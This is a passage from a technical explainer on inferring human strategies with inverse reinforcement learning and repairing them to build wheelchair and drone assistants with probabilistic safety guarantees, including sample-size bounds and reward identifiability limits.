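Q(detour) = −8c

The difference between these values must equal the logarithm of the odds:

4c − p = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847

The recordings place no further constraint on c and p. The algorithm reaches this equation by matching its predicted average counts to the user's. On average, the user takes 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 steps per trip and passes the cleaner 0.7 times. With both weights at 0, the predicted split is 50–50, which gives 6 steps and 0.5 passes. Subtracting the predicted counts from the user's gives −0.8 and +0.2, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weights to −0.08 and +0.02.

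| Round | Weight on a step | Weight on passing | Predicted share of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.080 | 0.020 | 58% |
| 2 | −0.126 | 0.032 | 63% |
| About 20 | −0.199 | 0.050 | 70% |

The fit is perfect, but the weight on passing is positive, which would mean that this user slightly enjoys driving past the cleaner. If the designers start with both weights at −1, the algorithm ends at −0.49 for a step and −1.13 for passing. These weights are more believable and fit exactly as well. The entropy rule determines the strategy here but not the weights, because infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy one equation.

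### Why the 2008 version takes risks

Ziebart and colleagues' first version, from 2008, assigned probabilities to whole paths instead of to actions. A path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths that earn more reward are more probable. This works well when the outcome of each action is certain, as when a taxi driver turns left and the car goes left. The team applied it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held back for testing. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 versions are identical when transitions are deterministic, as they are here.

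It is tempting to extend the path version to a random environment by multiplying each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. Gleave and Toyer use a simplified example from Ziebart's thesis to show why this goes wrong. A person can take a sure route to a goal worth 1, or a gamble that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The path version treats luck as something the person can choose. Without discounting, it puts the value of the gamble at

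ln(0.5 · e^1 + 0.5 · e^(−100)) = 0.31

This is a softened maximum over the outcomes, so the terrible outcome barely affects it. The causal version takes the ordinary average, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5. Under the path version, a person would therefore gamble a third of the time and almost always win, while under the causal version they would almost never gamble.

The same flaw distorts the weights that designers infer. Suppose that a user gambles on one trip in ten, so that 5% of trips end badly. For simplicity, let a bad ending be the only feature. The causal version matches the 5% when the penalty for a bad ending is 4.39. The path version matches it with a penalty of only 1.85, but its fitted user gambles and wins on 32% of trips, compared with 5% in reality. An assistant designed around the path version's penalty would act as if the user minded a bad ending less than half as much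 as the causal fit implies.

The problem is that the entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment as well as the randomness of the person's choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's share "bonus entropy", and it draws the fitted person towards places where outcomes are unpredictable. Causal entropy leaves this share out. Each action may depend only on what has happened so far, so the fitted person can't choose an action using knowledge of how it will turn out. This is still the usual fix. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which deals with very large groups of interacting agents, follows the same principle.

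Jansen et al. and Cubuktepe et al. call their method maximum-entropy IRL, which could mean either the causal or the non-causal version. The causal version is appropriate for their room because the cleaner moves at random and the chair can slip.

### Copying, and other ways to infer a reward

The simplest alternative, behavioural cloning, skips the reward. It treats the recordings as examples of "in this state, the user gave this command" and fits the strategy to them directly. It needs no transition probabilities and doesn't assume that the user is trying to achieve anything. In the shortcut example, it gives the correct 70–30 split.

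Cloning and IRL are closely related. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a copied strategy already provides a reward that fits it perfectly, the logarithm of each action's probability. In the shortcut example, this reward is ln 0.7 = −0.36 for the shortcut and ln 0.3 = −1.20 for the detour. The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1, so V is 0 and the formulas above return the same 70–30 split. However, designers can't learn anything about steps or cleaners from this reward.

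The 2025 method turns this trivial reward into a more useful one. First, an ordinary classifier estimates the strategy. Then the designers state something they already know about the reward, such as the value of one reference action in each state, or the average over all actions. A few regressions solve for the only reward that fits both the estimated strategy and what the designers stated. For example, if the designers declare that the detour is worth 0, the shortcut must be worth 0.85.

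The method shows openly what the designers have put in by hand. Any reward that fits, including the trivial one, is enough to compare two strategies in an unchanged environment. Finding the exact reward is worth the effort when the transition probabilities or the discount change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward. But the method's guarantees apply to states that the data cover, so it helps less with the many states missing from a few wheelchair drivers' data.

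Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives a range of rewards instead of a single one. Designers begin with a probability for every possible reward and update these probabilities with each command. In the shortcut example, the likely pairs of weights would lie along the line 4c − p = 0.847, and the starting probabilities would determine which of those pairs are most probable. This result would show the uncertainty that a single pair of weights leaves out. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that the approach was hard to scale beyond small problems with discrete states. The eight-by-eight wheelchair room is arguably small and discrete enough that this may be less of an obstacle there.

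Adversarial IRL, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2018, trains two programs against each other. One generates behaviour, and the other tries to distinguish it from the person's. The method derives a reward from the second program's classifications. It needs no transition probabilities and works on problems far too large for the backward pass described above.

Neither advantage matters much in the wheelchair room. The designers already have the transition probabilities, because they need them for the safety calculation. As Rawat and Rust explain, the proof that adversarial IRL finds the true reward, up to a constant, requires deterministic transitions and a reward that doesn't depend on the action. Maximum-entropy IRL seems a sensible choice for a room of this size.

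### What a reward adds to a copy

A copied strategy is most reliable in states the person visited. If the classifier uses features, cloning can also choose commands for unvisited states by treating them like similar visited ones. However, two states may look alike and still require opposite commands, for example when a chair blocks the usual way out of one of them. IRL instead predicts where each action would lead and estimates how much the person would value the result.

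Some evidence suggests that this difference matters in practice. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant". When two of its legs stopped working, a strategy learned by adversarial imitation failed completely, but a reward learned by adversarial IRL let the ant learn a new way to crawl. They also cite field experiments in economics in which a model of people's preferences, fitted only to the control group, accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. The largest published application that they know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%.

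Five people in a simulated room provide far less data than drivers on public roads, so most of the human strategy comes from the features and the assumption of Boltzmann rationality. Two weights and the formulas for Q and V determine all 6,912 numbers, including those for states nobody drove through. Gleave and Toyer warn that rewards which agree on everything in the recordings can still lead to different behaviour in states the person never visited.

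The shortcut example shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose someone moves a table and the detour now takes 6 steps instead of 8. The log-odds of taking the shortcut become 2c − p. The predicted share of trips on which the user takes the shortcut is 61% with the first pair of fitted weights, −0.199 and 0.050, and 47% with the second pair, −0.49 and −1.13. A copy of the old strategy would still take the shortcut on 70% of trips.

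More recordings in the old room wouldn't settle which prediction is right. The weights can also mislead if the user took the detour for a reason that isn't among the features, such as a smoother floor. In the second pair, the penalty for passing the cleaner accounts for those detours. If someone put the cleaner away, that penalty would no longer apply, and the fitted user would take the shortcut on 88% of trips. The real user would still prefer the smoother floor and take it on 70%, as before.

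## How is the inferred strategy used to build a safe autonomy protocol?

Once designers have inferred a human strategy, they can calculate the probability that someone following it would reach the exit without crashing. For one of the five wheelchair drivers studied by Jansen and colleagues, this probability was 0.546, below the required 0.7. The designers then look for the smallest change to the strategy that raises the probability to 0.7, and build an assistant that produces this change when it shares control with the driver.

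Jansen and colleagues introduced the method in 2016. Cubuktepe and colleagues, mostly the same team, replaced its optimisation step with a better one in a 2019 preprint and a 2020 journal article. Fu and Topcu had already shown how to guarantee formal requirements by switching control between a person and a program. According to Cubuktepe and colleagues, earlier blending methods had offered statistical confidence bounds at best, so the Jansen and Cubuktepe studies were the first to combine blending with a formal guarantee.

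### From recorded commands to an assistant

The method has five steps:

1. Volunteers steer the machine in a simulator, which records every command.
2. Maximum-entropy IRL turns each volunteer's commands into a human strategy.
3. PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, calculates the probability that this strategy meets the specification.
4. If the probability is too low, an optimiser finds the closest strategy that does meet the specification. This is the repaired strategy.
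5. The designers choose a human weight b for each state and solve the blend formula for the autonomy strategy.

All the heavy computing happens before assisted driving starts. During a trip, the machine only looks up the autonomy strategy for the current state and mixes it with the user's command.

"Closest" has an exact meaning here. The optimiser compares the two strategies for every action in every state and takes the largest difference it finds anywhere:

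distance = max over all s, α of |σ_human(s, α) − σ_repaired(s, α)|

At a distance of 0.03, no action's probability changes by more than three percentage points in any state. Only the largest difference counts, so a repair that alters every state in the room by 0.03 scores the same as one that alters a single state by 0.03.

For the last step, the designers rearrange the blend formula:

σ_autonomy(s, α) = (σ_repaired(s, α) − b(s) · σ_human(s, α)) / (1 − b(s))

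The result must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the human weight, because the assistant can't remove the user's own share of an action from the blend. When a repair lowers an action's probability from h to h − d, the human weight in that state can be at most 1 − d/h, so smaller repairs allow a larger human weight.

Jansen and colleagues include b in the optimisation, so the optimiser reports when no solution exists. Cubuktepe and colleagues repair the strategy first and apply b afterwards, so designers who follow this later version have to check the limit themselves. In the journal article, Cubuktepe and colleagues set b from the safety check, giving the human strategy less weight in states from which it is less likely to succeed.

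### Repairing the five-state strategy

In the five-state example, the user takes each risky action with probability 0.5 and reaches the bad state s2 with probability 0.25, while the limit is 0.21. The repair has to lower x, the probability of the risky action in s0, or y, the probability of the risky action in s1, or both. Since only the largest change counts, the best repair lowers both by the same amount:

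(0.4 + 0.2x)² = 0.21, so x = y = 0.29

The largest change is 0.21. (It matches the limit only by coincidence.)

The designers then solve for the autonomy strategy. With b = 0.5, the user contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the probability of each risky action. The assistant must contribute the remaining 0.04 from its half of the blend, so it takes the risky action with probability 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08. The table gives Jansen and colleagues' solutions for several weights. Its last column adds how often the machine would do something other than what the user just commanded.

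| Human weight b | Assistant's probability of each risky action | Probability in the blend | Commands replaced by a different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.582 | 0 | 0.29 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 45% |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 50% |

The last column gives the share of commands that the machine replaces, which is (1 − b)/2. The machine carries out the user's command with probability b and otherwise draws a command from the autonomy strategy. Because this user chooses by coin flip, a drawn command differs from the user's half the time.

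The assistant takes more risks as its own weight grows. At b = 0.5 it has to be very cautious to make up for the user, whereas at b = 0 it has full control and can take the risky action as often as the limit permits. Above b = 0.582, the blend exceeds the limit even if the assistant never takes a risky action. Jansen and colleagues found this value by optimising b as well, a variant they call generalized blending.

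All four assistants produce the same strategy and the same risk, provided the user really does flip a coin. But they would feel very different to use, since one replaces about a fifth of the user's commands and another replaces half. The distance between the two strategies doesn't measure this difference. Designers who care about the user's sense of control have good reason to choose the highest weight that works.

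The choice of distance also affects which repair is preferred. Instead of lowering both probabilities to 0.29, a repair could lower x to 0.1 and leave s1 unchanged, because 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21. The largest change would nearly double, to 0.4, but the assistant would interfere in only one state.

*Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, a 2025 conference paper by Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, studies the same repair problem with a different distance: the sum of the largest change, the average change over all states and the number of states that change. The one-state repair has the smaller distance, 1.48 compared with 2.29 for the two-state repair. A wheelchair user might well prefer one firm correction near the cleaner to slight interference everywhere, but the researchers didn't ask users in any of these studies.

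### Occupancy measures and bisection

The five-state repair takes one line of algebra because it has only two unknowns. The wheelchair room has thousands, and the equations multiply them together. The chance of success from one cell depends on the product of the strategy in that cell and the chance of success from the next cell, which in turn depends on the strategy there.

The same difficulty appears on a small scale in the five-state example, where the risk contains the product of x and y. The strategies (x = 0.1, y = 0.5) and (x = 0.5, y = 0.1) both have an acceptable risk of exactly 0.21, but the strategy halfway between them, x = y = 0.3, has a risk of 0.2116, which exceeds the limit. The set of acceptable strategies is therefore not convex, meaning that a mixture of two acceptable strategies may not be acceptable. An optimiser can't rely on convexity here to make large problems manageable.

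Jansen and colleagues could solve this nonlinear problem only for very small examples. For the wheelchair room, they used a greedy method. It starts from the Markov chain that the human strategy produces and repeatedly adjusts its probabilities, within the range that the available actions can achieve, until the chain meets the specification. A linear program, an optimisation in which unknowns never multiply each other, then finds a strategy that matches the adjusted chain. This strategy meets the specification, but it may change the human strategy more than necessary.

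Cubuktepe and colleagues avoid the products by using different unknowns. Instead of asking how likely each action is in a state, they ask how often it happens over a whole run. The occupancy measure m(s, α) is the expected number of times that the machine is in state s and takes action α. Because the machine must leave a state as often as it enters it, the counts satisfy a balance equation for every state in which a run doesn't end:

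Σ_α m(s, α) = start(s) + Σ_s′ Σ_α P(s′, α, s) · m(s′, α)

Here start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The equation contains no products of unknowns, because the designers already know the transition probabilities P.

In the five-state example, the user takes actions a and b an average of 0.5 times each per run, so the machine reaches s1 in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 of runs. The user takes c and d in s1 an average of 0.25 times each per run, so the chance of ending in s2 is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.25, as before. The counts for c and d already include the chance of reaching s1, so there is no need to multiply by it again.

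Dividing each count by the total for its state turns the counts back into a strategy. In the example, c has a probability of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

Averaging the counts of the two strategies exactly at the risk limit now gives a strategy whose risk is also exactly 0.21. This strategy has x = 0.30 and y = 0.28, which is slightly more cautious than the halfway point that failed.

The optimiser also has to keep the repaired strategy close to the human one. Let N(s) be the total count for state s, and let d be the largest change allowed. Then every action must satisfy

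|m(s, α) − σ_human(s, α) · N(s)| ≤ d · N(s)

If d is unknown, it multiplies the unknown N(s) and the difficulty returns. But if the designers fix d, the whole problem is linear, and standard software can tell them whether any solution exists. A larger allowance never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, so they can home in on the smallest workable d by bisection, halving the range at each step:

| Allowed change d | Lowest risk achievable | Within 0.21? | Range that remains |
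|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.160 | Yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.203 | Yes | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.226 | No | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | 0.214 | No | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 0.2188 | 0.208 | Yes | 0.1875 to 0.2188 |

Ten steps narrow the range to about 0.001. The time for each step grows only polynomially with the number of states, so the method finds the lowest possible value of the largest change, to any chosen accuracy, in a reasonable time.

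Kobialka and colleagues prove that their version of the repair problem is nonconvex and conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Nonconvexity alone doesn't imply this, since Cubuktepe and colleagues' problem is also nonconvex and bisection solves it in polynomial time. Kobialka and colleagues' version may well be harder, though, because it also includes a count of the changed states, which bisection doesn't remove.

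Further requirements are easy to add. An expected cost, such as the average time to the exit, is linear in the counts because it is the sum of each action's cost times its count. Some specifications depend on the past, such as one that requires a drone to patrol three regions in order. Cubuktepe and colleagues handle these by adding a small memory to each state that records how much of the task the machine has completed. The specification then becomes a requirement to reach certain states, and the same equations apply.

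They also mention comparing the occupancy measures of the two strategies instead of their action probabilities. This would keep the repaired strategy close to the user's in states the user visits often and allow larger changes in other states.

### What the experiments found

For the driver whose inferred strategy succeeded with probability 0.546, Jansen and colleagues computed an autonomy strategy that would succeed with probability 0.906 on its own. Blending the two gave a probability of 0.747. They accepted this lower figure because the method aims to change the person's behaviour as little as the specification permits. But the specification's required probability of 0.7 allows failure on up to three trips in ten, which is acceptable in a simulator but would be alarming in a real wheelchair.

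The same driver then tried the finished assistant. According to Jansen and colleagues, it mostly corrected the driver's intentionally bad choices. They don't say how many runs the driver made, and they report detailed results only for this participant. They also simulated the blended strategy and found that it avoided a crash in roughly 70% of cases. The simulation confirms the calculation but doesn't test the model of the driver, because it used the inferred strategy.

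Cubuktepe and colleagues repeated the wheelchair task, again with five people, and added the drone patrol with three. The required success probability was again 0.7, but the inferred drone strategy succeeded only about half the time. The table compares the greedy and exact methods by the largest change each made and how long each took to solve the problem.

| Task | States | Greedy: largest change | Greedy: seconds | Exact: largest change | Exact: seconds |
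|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 grid | 2,304 | 0.15 | 14 | 0.03 | 31 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 3,600 | 0.23 | 24 | 0.04 | 45 |
| 12 × 12 grid | 14,400 | 0.34 | 251 | 0.05 | 452 |
| 20 × 20 grid | 40,000 | 0.37 | 913 | 0.05 | 1,682 |
| Drone | 15,625 | 0.418 | 481 | 0.038 | 749 |

(Jansen and colleagues' text gives a largest change of 0.27 for their driver, while their own table has 0.15 for a grid of the same size. The two figures may come from different human strategies.)

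Both methods meet the specification, but the exact one changes the person's strategy much less. It takes roughly twice as long as the greedy method when run to the end. In the journal article, Cubuktepe and colleagues also stopped the exact method as soon as it matched the greedy result. This took 8 seconds on the 8 × 8 grid, compared with 14 for the greedy method, and 336 seconds on the largest grid, compared with 913.

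Changes of at most three percentage points can raise the success rate from 0.546 to 0.7 because they add up over a trip. The shortest route takes 14 moves. A driver who gets through each move safely with probability 0.958 would complete the trip about 55% of the time, and raising that probability to 0.975 would increase this to about 70%. A driver who wanders takes more moves, which gives the assistant more chances to help.

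Stricter requirements take larger changes. When Cubuktepe and colleagues raised the drone's required success rate from 0.7 to 0.9, the exact method's largest change rose from 0.038 to 0.093. The greedy method found no solution within an hour. They then also limited the average time the drone could take to reach the next region:

| Limit on average time | Largest change, success rate 0.7 | Largest change, success rate 0.9 |
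|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0.126 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 0.380 | 0.598 |

A change of 0.598 is large because it means that, in at least one state, the assistant has to move an action's probability by about 60 percentage points, for example from 0.7 to 0.1. The human weight in that state can't exceed about 0.4. The small changes in the first set of results therefore depend on a lenient specification. Under a tight deadline, the person and the assistant may act quite differently even though the repair is the smallest possible.

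Memory is also a limit. Adding a second cleaner to the 8 × 8 room raises the number of states from 2,304 to 82,944 and the number of transitions to more than five million, which exhausted the 8 GB of memory on Jansen and colleagues' computer in 2016. Better hardware helps, but each additional moving obstacle multiplies the number of states.

### What the guarantee covers

Jansen and colleagues guarantee that the blend meets the specification only "assuming that the user behaves according to the human strategy obtained beforehand". The guarantee also depends on the cleaner moving as the designers think it does. The mathematics doesn't show that any actual person's commands follow the inferred strategy. Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people don't change how they drive in response to the assistance.

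The exact method leaves little room for error in the inferred human strategy. A repaired strategy that satisfies the specification with a margin could usually move closer to the user's own strategy, so the optimiser uses up that margin. In the five-state example, the repaired strategy has a risk of exactly 0.21. Designers who want a margin have to write it into the specification, for instance by requiring 0.8 when they need 0.7.

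The method keeps the probabilities of the user's commands as close as it can to their original values, but those values may not reflect what the user wants. Suppose the user in the five-state example always wants the safer actions, b and d, but communicates through a brain-computer interface that garbles half the commands. The inferred strategy is still uniform, so the repair keeps the risky actions at 29%. An assistant that always chose b and d would carry out the user's wishes every time and cut the risk to 0.16, but the method would rate it as a worse repair because it changes the probabilities by 0.5 instead of 0.21. If the user instead wants the risky action half the time, 29% is a sensible compromise. The method produces the same assistant in both cases because the recorded commands are the same.

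The specification doesn't come from the commands either. Designers write it themselves, and they don't use the reward function that IRL inferred again once it has produced the human strategy. This helps when several reward functions fit the commands equally well. In the shortcut example, very different penalties for steps and for passing the cleaner explain a 70–30 split equally well, and designers would build the same assistant from any of them as long as the room stays the same. But the method doesn't check whether the specification matches the user's goal, so the user who wants to reach the light switch gets a proof of safe passage to the exit. Jansen and colleagues suggest inferring specifications from predictions of the user's goal, but leave this to future work.

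### Formal synthesis with learned human models since 2025

Designers of autonomous robots increasingly generate a controller from a specification instead of building one and checking it afterwards, according to the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025). The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) says that combining formal guarantees with the adaptability of machine learning is still a major challenge. Using an inferred human strategy raises this problem because the strategy is a learned component inside a formal proof.

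The closest recent successor, *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025), designs an assistant for a driver who follows another car. A learning program builds a model of a simulated driver, with 13 states and 52 transitions, instead of inferring a reward. It feeds the simulated driver sequences of inputs, each one of four levels of distance to the car ahead, and records how the driver accelerates or brakes. Because the program chooses the inputs, it can explore rare and dangerous situations that recordings of ordinary driving may miss.

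The assistant designed by Hajnorouzi and colleagues leaves the driver alone when the gap is safe, gives a hint when the risk rises, and brakes when it becomes critical. Jansen and colleagues guarantee a probability of success, whereas Hajnorouzi and colleagues treat the design as a game that the assistant must win against everything the driver model and the surroundings can do. Both guarantees depend on the human behaving as the learned model predicts, although the second sounds stronger.

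Hajnorouzi and colleagues address that condition by testing the finished assistant against the full simulated driver, which is more complex than the 13-state model, and using any failures to improve the model. They had not yet applied this improvement loop in their case study. The simulated driver is also a psychological model rather than a person, so the program could query it as many times as needed, while a wheelchair user would not have the patience to answer so many questions.

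Kobialka and colleagues use a repaired strategy as advice. In their example, an impatient loan applicant has a 41% chance of ending up without a loan, mostly because they tend to quit when the bank asks them to revise the application. The smallest repair that brings this chance below 20% changes only that decision, lowering the probability of quitting from 70% to 14%. Because the applicant can ignore the advice, the method needs no blend formula, but it also can't guarantee the better outcome.

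They learned their models of the process from real records, including bank loan applications and music-streaming sessions, but generated the users' starting strategies at random. Repairs for the loan models took about a second on average. For the larger streaming models, built from at least half of the sessions, every run with a risk limit between 0.17 and 0.33 timed out. Limits in this range were hard because looser ones needed no repair and the strictest ones often had no solution.

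In *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026) guarantee, with a certain probability, that a robot identifies the user's goal correctly. The founding studies took the user's intent as given. Tung, Gupta and colleagues achieve this guarantee partly by rearranging the objects on a table so that noisy commands towards one object are less likely to be mistaken for commands towards another. Like the earlier guarantees, theirs depends on an assumption about the user, in this case that the noise in their commands stays within a known bound.

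*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) deals with robots that move among people without knowing beforehand how those people will act. The method restricts only the robot's actions so that a safety condition holds with a chosen probability, and it keeps the robot further away when predictions about people are uncertain. A wheelchair assistant can't keep its distance from its user, because the user's commands go straight into the blended control signal.

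## How much can commands reveal, with few samples and with unlimited data?

Jansen and colleagues calculate that 265 samples are enough to estimate a driver's chance of a safe trip to within 0.1, with 99% confidence. For an error of 0.05, Cubuktepe and colleagues require 1,060. A longer recording would shrink the error further, but even unlimited data from one room can't show which reward function a person follows, because many reward functions lead to exactly the same commands there and to very different commands once somebody moves the furniture.

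### Where 265 and 1,060 come from

Both numbers follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from the true average. Suppose a driver's true chance of a safe trip is q, and the driver completes a fraction q̂ of n independent trips safely. Then, for any error ε,

Pr(|q̂ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For 99% confidence, designers set the right-hand side to 0.01 and solve for n:

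n ≥ ln(2 / 0.01) / (2ε²) = 5.298 / (2ε²)

An error of 0.1 gives 264.9, and an error of 0.05 gives 1,059.7. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so an error of 0.01 would take almost 26,500. (Jansen and colleagues print the bound with ε instead of ε². That version would ask for only 27 samples, so their 265 must come from the squared one.)

The inequality holds for any strategy in a room of any size, provided that the trials are independent of one another and all come from one fixed strategy.

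### Commands or trips?

Jansen and colleagues define a sample as a single command. Cubuktepe and colleagues do too, but they ask for 1,060 "demonstrations", which usually means whole trips. A trip takes at least 14 commands, so the two readings require very different amounts of data. The inequality applies to trips, because a single command is neither a safe trip nor a crash.

| Number of samples | Error if each sample is a trip | Most trips that this many commands can make up | Error from that many trips |
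|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 0.10 | 18 | 0.38 |
| 1,060 | 0.05 | 75 | 0.19 |

IRL learns from every command, while a tally of safe trips uses only the outcome of each trip, so an IRL model with two unknown weights may well need few trips. But the accuracy of its estimates then depends on the model, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer bounds the error.

Treating commands as independent trials doesn't work either. Each command depends on where the chair is, which depends on the commands before it, so one bad turn near the cleaner can lead to a string of dodges. Even trips may not be independent. Suppose a driver completes 90% of trips safely when rested and 20% when tired, and is tired half the time. The true average is 55%. If the designers record all 265 trips on a day when the driver is rested, they will get about 90%, and the formula will still give an error bound of 0.1.

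Counting commands can't establish a limit on how much the inferred strategy differs from the driver's actual intent, although both studies also present the inequality as such a limit. A driver who wants to reach the light switch beside the door gives the same commands as one who wants to leave, however many trips the designers record.

The inequality also doesn't cover errors from a wrong behavioural model. In the five-state example, the single-weight model misses both of the user's 50–50 choices by about two percentage points, and further runs don't reduce this error.

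### States that hardly ever come up

A recording of 265 commands can cover at most 265 of the 2,304 states in the 8 × 8 room, which leaves at least 88% of the states with no data. With 1,060 commands, at least 54% have none. The real gaps are larger because every trip starts in the same corner and drivers repeatedly pass through the same cells.

To estimate every action probability in every state to within 0.1, with 99% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate, designers would need about 722 visits to each state. This is higher than 265 because 9,216 estimates have to be right together. Even if the driver visited all the states equally often, 722 visits to each would take 1.7 million commands.

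Many states don't need this precision. If a state comes up on one trip in 100, misjudging what the driver does there changes the chance of a safe trip by at most one percentage point. But there are about 2,000 such states, and the errors can add up. The states next to the cleaner also matter more than most, and good drivers avoid them, so recordings of better drivers reveal less about what they do in an emergency. In 18 trips, the designers have an 83% chance of never seeing a particular state that comes up once in 100 trips.

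In a simulator, designers can get around this by starting the chair close to the cleaner. With 265 such starts from one position, they could estimate any one action's probability there to within 0.1. But a driver who suddenly finds the cleaner two cells away might not react like one who has watched it approach.

### Two rewards that fit equally well

Now suppose the designers have unlimited recordings. In the shortcut example, they still can't tell apart the pairs of penalties that satisfy 4c − p = 0.847, where c is the penalty per step and p the penalty for passing the cleaner. Here are two such pairs, with their predictions for a room where the detour takes 6 steps instead of 8:

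| Penalty per step | Penalty for passing | Shortcuts in the old room | Shortcuts in the new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.153 | 70% | 46% |
| 1 | 3.153 | 70% | 24% |

In the new room, the log-odds of taking the shortcut are 2c − p, which equals 0.847 − 2c for every pair of penalties that fits the recordings from the old room. A larger c therefore means fewer shortcuts, and the old recordings set no upper limit on c. If the designers assume only that neither penalty is negative, the user could take the shortcut on anywhere from almost none to 60% of trips.

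The example is extreme because it has only one choice, which gives one equation for two unknowns. In the grid, the driver makes thousands of different choices, and with enough data these would usually determine two weights. This works because the designers assume that the reward depends only on their two features. If they allow a separate reward for each state and action, many different rewards will again fit the same choices.

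### Changing a reward without changing behaviour

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that only two kinds of change to a reward leave a person's strategy the same.

The first, potential shaping, gives every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The chair gains the potential of each state it enters and loses it on leaving. Over a trip, all the potentials cancel except those at the start and the end, so all routes between the same two points gain or lose the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which strategies are best.

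The two pairs in the table differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 4 at the start and 0 at the exit. The second pair adds a penalty of 0.5 per step and 2 for passing the cleaner. The shortcut loses 4 × 0.5 + 2 = 4, and the detour also loses 8 × 0.5 = 4, so the change cancels when the routes are compared. In the new room, the detour has 6 steps and loses only 3, so the change no longer cancels.

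The second change applies when the reward may depend on where the machine ends up as well as on the command. Designers can then move reward from one outcome to another, as long as the average reward for each command stays the same. For example, the wheelchair goes where the command points with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. If designers lower the reward for going right after the command "right" in one cell by 3 and raise the reward for slipping by 7, the average change is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 7 = 0. The user's strategy therefore stays the same, even though slipping is now more rewarding relative to going right.

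Designers can infer the scale of a person's reward from commands only if they already know how erratically the person chooses. However, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks strategies.

Skalse and Abate prove this for two versions of Boltzmann choice and find the same ambiguity in both. In the first, the person values each action as if they would choose perfectly from then on. In the second, the causal-entropy model, they expect to keep choosing at random in the same way.

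A person who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who sometimes does. If a user always takes the shortcut, the designers learn only that p is smaller than 4c, whereas a 70–30 split in favour of the shortcut would also show them how much smaller. Skalse and Abate find that, in all but the smallest problems, perfect behaviour doesn't determine how a person would rank the strategies they didn't choose.

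### Harmless in the old room, unreliable in a new one

If a person is Boltzmann-rational, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that any reward that fits the person's complete strategy ranks all strategies in that environment in the same order as the true reward. So an assistant can plan with the wrong one of two fitting rewards and still pick the right route.

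The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose a mechanic fixes the wheelchair so that it slips only 10% of the time. The reward that assumes the user enjoys skidding now changes the value of "right" by 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 7 = −2 on average. An assistant with this reward would start to avoid "right" in that cell for no reason. With changes of −3,000 and 7,000, which fit the old recordings just as well, the average would be −2,000, enough to outweigh almost everything else in the assistant's decision.

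A change in discounting has a similar effect through potential shaping. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a cell has a potential of 10. Entering the cell adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. If the assistant plans with γ = 0.8 instead, the discounted penalty for leaving shrinks to 8 and the assistant gains 1 from every visit, so it would detour through a cell that the user doesn't care about.

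Skalse and Abate show that any change in the transition probabilities, however small, is enough to lose the guarantee. Some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour then differ in the new environment as much as a reward and its exact opposite, which is the most their measure allows. The same is true of any change in the discount, unless the person's actions have no effect on where the machine goes.

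These are worst-case results and don't mean that transfer usually fails. Most people would immediately dismiss a reward of 7,000 for skidding. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that designers might do better if the true reward is probably simple and the method they use favours simple rewards. But the judgement that a reward is too strange to be true comes from the designers, not the recordings.

### A preference or a mistake?

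So far, we have assumed that the designers know how the person turns a reward into commands. If they don't, they can't infer both this process and the reward from behaviour alone, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018. They explain behaviour with a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into commands and includes any flaws in the person's reasoning. If any planner is allowed, any reward can explain any behaviour.

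The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help either. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, some degenerate explanations always survive a preference for simple combinations of reward and planner. For the user who takes the shortcut on 70% of trips, the possible explanations include these:

- The user dislikes steps and dislikes passing the cleaner, and tends to choose the better route.
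- The user likes steps and likes passing the cleaner, and tends to choose the worse route.
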